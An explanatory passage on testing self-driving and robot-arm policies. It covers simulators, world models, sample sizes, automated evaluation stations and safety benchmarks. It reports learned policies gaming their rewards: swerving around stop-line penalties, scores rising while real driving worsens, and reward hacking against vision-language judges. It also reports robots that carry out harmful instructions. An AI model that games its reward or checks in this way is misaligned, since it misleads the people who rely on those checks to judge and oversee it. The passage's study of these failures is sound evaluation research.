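Developers also use scores like these as training rewards. A program can easily check whether a simulated car hit something or left its lane, but it is much harder to check whether the car was courteous, suitably cautious or right to break a rule. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) have not found a general way to decide even whether a car gave way at a stop line. A car may slow down for another reason, or rightly keep going because the gap is large enough.

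Training on the checkable part of driving can still produce a strong policy. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the road users and learn from their encounters with each other. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy this way on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human examples (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). It beat the best specialised policies on three benchmarks and averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation.

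Sisask and colleagues tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy it. Their reward penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but each line covered only the lane entering the intersection. The policy learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. These swerves accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in CARLA. Most of the rest arose because CARLA's rule differed from theirs and also penalised cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed.

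Penalising every car that drives through the intersection on red would close the loophole, but it would also punish a car that a police officer had waved through.

The policy also developed its own convention for right of way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. The reward had not penalised crossing stop lines, and removing them from the policy's input changed the result in only one encounter. Copies of one policy can share such a convention safely, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

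A small amount of human driving data can reduce the collisions a driving policy causes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave a policy +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They added a penalty for acting differently from a second policy that had learned from 30 minutes of human driving. Among replayed human traffic, the penalty reduced the share of trips with an at-fault collision from 2.1% to 0.7%, but the share in which the policy left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The replayed drivers couldn't react to the policy, so this is a limited test of how it would drive among people.

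### Better scores, worse driving

NAVSIM's first scoring formula gives no weight to driving in the right direction. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of driving plans. The plans in each pair were alike on everything the formula counts, but one went the wrong way, by an average of 8.8 metres. The average scores of the wrong-way plans and their counterparts differed by about 0.00002.

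Reinforcement learning raised the score of ReCogDrive-2B, a published driving policy, from 0.863 to 0.905, but the policy's compliance with the direction of travel fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its planned paths became much more jagged. Another published policy, NoRD, improved on almost every measure after reinforcement learning, perhaps because it started from a lower level.

The jagged paths lose few points because NAVSIM passes each plan through a simulated controller, which smooths it before scoring. Zhu and colleagues tested the policies in a closed-loop simulator on 288 difficult scenes, first with such a controller and then with the car following each plan exactly. The table shows the average scores before and after reinforcement learning.

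| Policy | With a controller | Following the plan exactly |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.45 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.49 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.79 → 0.40 |
| NoRD | 0.46 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.67 |

Qwen-Drive's failures show why single plans can mislead. In an earlier set of runs without the controller, 83% of its plans after reinforcement learning included slowing down. But it made a new plan every half-second, and in 196 of 287 scenes each new plan set a higher speed for the same moment than the previous plan had. The slowdown was repeatedly postponed, and the car sometimes left the road. An open-loop test would have shown only that the individual plans were sensible.

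These results show that an improvement can depend on a part of the system that the developer may later change. They don't prove that the training would make a real car drive worse, because real cars also have controllers between the plan and the wheels.

### Generated streets

People build simulators such as CARLA by hand, which limits how varied and realistic they can be. A newer method, Gaussian splatting, reconstructs a street from a recorded drive. Software fits many soft, coloured blobs to the recorded images and can then draw the scene from a slightly different position. NAVSIM's second version uses this method for its sideways views. The drawn images become unreliable if the car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded what was there.

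A learned world model can generate driving scenes that were never recorded. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to generate interactive scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with lasers. Engineers can start from a real drive, a dashcam video or a written description, then change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. The generated scene responds to the car's actions, so the test is closed-loop.

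Conventional driving simulators are limited to what a company's cars have recorded, a Waymo spokeswoman told reporters, according to TTNews. Waymo has used a different kind of simulator to create a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

Developers have a strong case for simulation, because there is no other practical way to test a car on the rarest events before it encounters them. Even Waymo's fleet would encounter a once-in-100-million-mile hazard only about twice a year, and its software might change between the two encounters. Nobody can safely stage the hazard with real pedestrians. In a simulator, engineers can repeat it a thousand times at different speeds and test every new software version on it.

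### Checking a simulator against the road

The most direct way to check a simulator is to drive a real street and then simulate the same drive. *Cam2Sim* (2026) makes a preliminary check of this kind on 450 metres of a quiet residential street in Munich. It compares the real drive with a plain CARLA reconstruction and with a version that uses Gaussian splatting for the images, to see whether the road, the parked cars and the car's path match.

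Other checks are statistical. Waymo runs a public challenge that compares the behaviour of simulated road users with recorded behaviour, and Cornelisse and colleagues used its realism measure. If 5% of real drivers brake hard in some situation, about 5% of simulated drivers should too. But this mostly tests common behaviour, not rare behaviour such as reversing down a slip road. For its world model, Waymo published many videos but no numerical measure of realism.

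How realistic a simulator has to be depends on its use. Rowe and colleagues trained a driving policy in a simulator where cars and pedestrians were plain boxes, then adapted its vision to real images. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the policy scored slightly higher than policies trained on human driving. The simulator with boxes was enough for the policy to learn how to move among other road users, but it couldn't be used to test whether the policy would recognise a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, another of the scenes Waymo generated.

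The most useful check on a simulator is to compare the failures it predicts with those on the road, but this gets harder as the driving policy improves. Suppose a policy makes a particular serious mistake once every 10,000 miles. A million miles of road driving will contain about 100 of these mistakes, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. If a better policy makes the mistake a hundredth as often, the same distance will contain about one, which is too few to check the simulator's prediction well.

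The failures that remain in simulation also become less informative. Apple's policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios based on Waymo's recordings. Its developers, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, reviewed all 187 and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated driver swerved into the car or the scenario began with a collision already under way. The developers were judging their own policy, but if they are roughly right, 97% of its collisions came from faults in the test.

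There may be nothing to compare a simulation with if no car has recorded the event it depicts. For example, if a simulated elephant always backs away from the car, a driving policy could pass a thousand elephant tests by driving straight at it. Engineers can still learn from a simulated failure by judging whether the scene could really happen, but a simulated success is weaker evidence because it depends on the elephant behaving realistically.

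Developers can partly make up for the shortage of real failures by keeping old versions of their software and checking whether a simulator reproduces the mistakes those versions made on the road. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in the autumn of 2026, so the same software version should make the same mistake in a good simulation of those roads. A simulation that doesn't reproduce the mistake shouldn't be trusted to show that the repair works. Reproducing it is good evidence that the simulator is realistic for construction zones, but the next version of the software will probably fail in some other situation, which this check doesn't cover.

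## Robots: slow trials and no automatic sign of success

Waymo's cars produce evidence about their safety while carrying passengers, but a robot arm in a laboratory produces almost none unless someone stages a trial, watches it and clears up afterwards. General-purpose policies, often called vision-language-action models, now control many of these arms by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements.

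Software often comes with tests that a program can rerun after every change. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, points out that the physical world has no such tests. Somebody has to decide what counts as success, and every check takes time on a robot or in a simulator.

### One mug, one trial

Suppose the hotel wants to know which of two policies for its kitchen robot arm is better at putting mugs on a rack. Before each trial, a person sets out the mug, the rack and a few other dishes. The mug has to start in the same position for both policies, because an arm may be able to grasp it with the handle pointing one way but not the other.

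The person then gives the instruction and watches the policy run, ready to stop the arm before it breaks something. After the run, a mug standing on the rack counts as a success, but somebody has to decide whether to count one that hangs over the edge, or one that got there after the arm knocked over a glass. Finally, the person puts everything back for the next trial.

None of this is difficult, but together it takes a lot of time. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing one policy, OpenVLA, with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human work.

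Deciding what to test is also hard. A general-purpose policy should accept any reasonable instruction in any room, and nobody can list them all. Even a crude list of 50 objects, ten actions, 20 rooms and five kinds of lighting gives 50,000 combinations. One five-minute trial of each would take about 4,200 hours, or two working years. Testers have to pick a tiny sample, and a different sample might favour a different policy.

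### Better robots need more trials

To tell apart two policies with success rates p and q, testers need about this many trials of each:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

The constants again stand for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Each row of the table compares a policy with one that fails half as often.

| Success rates | Trials per policy | Time for both, at five minutes a trial |
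|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | About 200 | 33 hours |
| 98% and 99% | About 2,300 | 385 hours |
| 99.8% and 99.9% | About 23,500 | 3,900 hours |

The middle row would take one person nearly ten working weeks. The improvement is proportionally the same each time, but the failures needed to detect it become rarer.

Published tests are usually far smaller. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 robotics papers, which typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. With ten trials, a measured success rate of 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026). In an example from the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), two policies are tested in 20 trials each, and the one that leads by 18 percentage points still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse of the two.

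Testers can run fewer trials if they choose tasks that the policies complete about half the time. This helps a researcher compare two methods, but it doesn't help a hotel that needs a robot arm to succeed 99% of the time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) recommends sequential tests, which examine the evidence as it arrives and stop once a difference is clear. It also recommends scores more detailed than pass or fail.

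Arkhangelskiy gets more information from each trial by timing it. Four policies moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and the test compared the full range of times each policy took. With 25 to 30 trials per object, the test could distinguish two close pairs of policies, but not the closest pair. A pass-or-fail comparison would need 600 to 1,500 paired trials to detect a difference of five points.

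A policy that is faster when it works isn't necessarily better, because it may fail more often. But success rates alone would not have shown that the best policy was about seven times slower than a person operating the same arm by remote control.

### Toyota's blind trials

The most careful published comparison is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model is a policy trained on many tasks at once. The institute trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then trained them further on single tasks and compared them with policies trained only on the same single task.

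Staff set up a starting arrangement of objects, ran each policy from it in random order, and then moved on to the next arrangement. They didn't know which policy they were running. To restore an arrangement, they moved the objects until the live camera picture matched an overlay of the original scene. They ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

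When the researchers combined the results across tasks, the large behaviour models with further training did better than the single-task policies and could match them with a third to a fifth of the task-specific data. The results for individual tasks were less clear. On 16 simulated tasks already included in the models' training, the models did significantly better than the single-task policies on only three under normal conditions, but on ten when the lighting, colours and textures changed.

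The study could still miss modest differences on single tasks. By the formula above, if policies succeed around half the time, the gap between them must be about 27 points for 50 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers acknowledge this limit and warn that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

They also had other staff recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, and these staff disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of the rechecked trials. That much disagreement hardly matters when one policy succeeds 50% of the time and another 80%. But if 2.31% of verdicts were wrong at random in a comparison of 99% with 98%, testers would need about 6,200 trials per policy instead of 2,300, and about 70% of the better policy's recorded failures would be scoring mistakes.

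After the trials, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. A software team could have rerun its tests, but repeating these real-world tests would have cost too much. The team instead checked the error's effect in a smaller simulated experiment and found it was small under normal conditions.

### Any task, in any room

Toyota's method gives reliable results for a few tasks in one kind of workspace. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) instead let testers at seven institutions choose their own scenes and instructions, all using the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies and hid their names. The tester ran both from closely matched starting positions, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100 and chose the better one.

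A common way to turn such choices into a ranking is to use the exam designers' formula, with an opponent's ability in place of a question's difficulty. Atreya and colleagues added estimates of task difficulty to the formula, because a task that both policies fail does not show which is better.

To check the ranking, testers also ran the other five policies on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials. The ranking from 612 paired comparisons matched the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full results came from the same scenes as the paired comparisons. Still, a ranking based on hundreds of instructions in dozens of scenes seems a better guide to a general-purpose policy than a precise score from tests on one table.

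RoboArena can't show whether the best policy is good enough for a particular job. Because testers choose their own tasks, they rarely change one thing at a time, which also makes it hard to find out why a policy fails. Arkhangelskiy adds that RoboArena's rankings lack confidence intervals.

### Stations that run without people

Zhou and colleagues automated both judging whether a trial succeeded and resetting the scene afterward. For each task, they trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on about 1,000 pictures of success and failure. They also trained a second policy to reset the scene, using about 100 demonstrations. Setting up a station took less than five hours.

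In one 24-hour run, an automated station completed about 850 trials with a drawer and needed human help three times. Across six policies and five tasks, the automatic results had an average correlation of 0.942 with tests run by people. At 850 trials a day, the 4,600 trials needed to tell a 99% success rate from a 98% one would take less than six days.

However, the station's mistakes would make that comparison unreliable. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at 50 trials with a toy eggplant and found three false successes, which occurred when the reset had failed. An error rate of 6%, or even 2%, would hide most of the failures that distinguish two excellent policies. Running more trials can't remove this error if it affects one policy more than the other.

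The robot can also change during a test. After about eight hours of continuous work, the motors overheated and the scores fell, so the station now rests for 20 minutes every six hours. A tester who ran one policy in the morning and another in the evening might have blamed the second policy for lower scores caused by hot motors. Running the policies in random order, as Toyota does, protects against this mistake.

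These stations cover only tasks for which someone has trained a success detector and a reset policy. *ScaleEvals* (2026) uses no resets. It tests five policies in scenes with five to seven objects, and acrylic barriers keep the objects within reach. A clumsy policy may make its own later attempts harder, so the starting conditions are less equal than Toyota's.

Better models make this kind of automation easier. With two hours of demonstrations, a general-purpose policy can already learn to tidy up after a test, and future ones may need only a few examples. This saves effort on simple tasks, but when a task is at the limit of what robots can do, tidying up after it may be as hard as the task itself.

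### Simulated copies of real scenes

A simulator can reset a scene instantly and read the position of every object. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of well-known laboratory scenes. The researchers placed photographs of the real background behind simulated objects, matched the colours of the arm and furniture, and adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements.

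The researchers wanted policies to rank in the same order in simulation as in reality, even if the success rates differed. The usual measure of agreement, Pearson's correlation r, is 1 when the simulated and real results lie on a rising straight line. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would therefore still have a correlation of 1.

For this reason they also introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across all policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 75% and 40%. If the simulator swaps the top two, MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the bottom two, MMRV is (0 + 0.35 + 0.35)/3,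 or about 0.23.

For six policies on tasks with Google's robot, SIMPLER had an average correlation of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056. But Zhou and colleagues later found that another policy, Open-π0, did very poorly at moving an eggplant into the sink in simulation but often succeeded on the real robot. Policies differ in how sensitive they are to a simulator's flaws, so a simulator that ranks some policies correctly may give misleading results for others.

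More recent simulators have the same strengths and weaknesses. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a real workspace, ranked three policies correctly on both of its tasks, but most of its simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) ranked two policies correctly in eight of nine comparisons, but its simulated success rates were off by 31 points on average. In the ninth comparison, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, and establishing a gap that small would take well over a thousand real trials per policy.

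*SimFoundry* (2026) shows why a single correction can't fix such errors. Two policies stacked dishes successfully in every real trial, but in simulation one succeeded 34% of the time and the other 64%. A third policy's success rate fell from 40% in real trials to zero in simulation. Multiplying all the simulated rates by the same number would still leave a false difference between the first two policies. *WorldComposer* (2026) did better. Its simulated success rates were close to the real ones for four types of policy on three tasks.

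### Video models as test beds

Physics simulators don't simulate cloth, liquids and other things that change shape well. A video model can instead generate what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the video generator Veo 2, with further training on robot recordings. The test is closed-loop because the policy reacts to the generated images.

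They compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks and checked the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The researchers then changed the background, added small or large toys, or replaced the object the robot had to move. For one policy, the predicted and real success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86, though this was based on only four data points, one for each kind of change.

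The generated trials lasted only eight seconds, and people still had to judge them. The model also simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects, and once made a new object appear while the gripper was holding another.

Two video models had even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced RoboArena's leaderboard for eight policies in 100 hours on one graphics processor. *ProWorld* (2026) tested three policies on four tasks. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a model reached a correlation of 0.98 for six policies, but it received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance. The policies therefore couldn't react to the generated pictures, which made this a weaker test of whether the model could replace a robot.

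| Test bed | What it compared | Correlation with real results | Order | Absolute success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | Six policies | 0.92 | Mostly kept | Can be far off |
| *DREAM* | Three policies | 0.98 and 0.99 | Kept | Mostly 7–14 points too low |
| *SimFoundry*, stacking dishes | Three policies | 0.88 | Kept | 36–66 points too low |
| *WorldComposer* | Four types of policy | 0.91 | Kept | Close |
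| Veo | One policy under four changes | 0.86 | Mostly kept | Too low |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies | 0.99 | Nearly kept | Not settled by a ranking |
| *ProWorld* | Three policies | 0.95 | Mostly kept | Not settled by a correlation |

Video models can also overestimate how often robots succeed, because most of the robot videos they learn from show successes. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the video model showed it succeeding. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that models showed success after failed grasps, which inflated the success rates of weak policies most. Extra training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, but this error was measured against another simulator, not a real robot.

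A developer choosing the best of twenty versions can use a simulator that ranks them correctly even if its success rates are wrong, then test the top two or three on a robot. But the hotel's decision depends on the absolute success rate. It might reject a good arm if the simulator's estimate is 30 points too low, or buy one that breaks many mugs if the estimate is 30 points too high.

### Where the reward comes from

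A developer who wants a robot to learn by trial and error needs to know whether each attempt succeeded, because that result is the training reward. Sensors are the most direct way to find out. For example, a switch can detect that a drawer is closed, but somebody has to install it, and it doesn't help with the next task.

In a simulator, a program can check the exact position of every object, but the condition it checks may still be wrong. Li, Luo and colleagues cite an analysis of failed simulated attempts, about a quarter of which involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted. They also cite a study of simulated walking and crawling in which nine of 67 policies earned high rewards, but both human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural.

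People can judge almost any task, but they are slow and sometimes disagree, so developers increasingly use vision-language models to detect success or failure from a video of the attempt. On FailBench, which Li, Luo and colleagues describe, the best of 13 such detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures identified correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. Another detector, used to generate training data, was right on only 43% of 130 video sequences.

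Such errors do the most damage early in training, when success is rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts and the detector is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures. It rewards about eight real successes and 21 failures, so nearly three-quarters of the rewards are false.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which false rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and only two out of five to a robot that had pulled a drawer open.

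*SOLE-R1* (2026) describes robots trained with a video-language model's judgements as the only reward. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 provided the rewards, training failed mainly through reward hacking, as policies learned behaviour that only looked like progress. With the specialised SOLE-R1 model, failures more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. These failures are safer because the developer can see that the robot hasn't learned.

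Developers can also make the judge stricter. In *VLAW* (2026), a model giving yes-or-no answers accepted too many failures, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%. This substantially reduced false successes, but a stricter threshold can also reject real ones. The final test still needs a different judge from the one used in training, or the tricks that earned the reward will also pass the test.

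### Success without safety

A robot arm can put a mug on the rack and still hit somebody on the way. Its safety depends on things a success rate doesn't measure, such as how hard it presses, how close it comes to people, and whether it should have followed the instruction at all.

*HazardArena* (2026) pairs each harmful but physically possible instruction with harmless ones that need similar movements, and tests them on a real robot arm with 100 trials per condition. A policy trained only on harmless examples completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones. In tasks that involved handing something to a baby, the rates were 89% and 82%. After training that included refusals, harmful completions fell to 0.4%, or two in 500, while success on harmless tasks stayed about the same.

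The original policy might have looked safer if it had been less skilful. It completed only 17% of the harmful tasks that involved mixing cleaning products, but the researchers note that a failed grasp can prevent the final harm after the robot has begun a dangerous procedure. A more skilful policy that followed harmful instructions just as readily would complete more of these tasks.

*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) avoids this by counting almost any movement after a harmful instruction as unsafe. By its strictest standard, ten model families acted unsafely every time. But an arm that moved away from a person's hand would also count as unsafe, so this result can't show how often the robots would have hurt someone.

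HazardArena's completion rates also don't measure force, speed or distance from people. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) addresses some of this by testing 24 policies against limits drawn from safety standards and hardware specifications. Its tests run in simulation, so collisions can't hurt anyone, but the simulated contact forces may be wrong.

Testers can't ethically put a real hand in the path of an arm that might crush it, so Choromanski and colleagues used their video model to look for unsafe behavior. In the generated scenes, the policy touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The team then rebuilt the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. The method can find dangers without hurting anyone, but a generated scene that ends safely is less reassuring because the video model has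 trouble simulating contact.
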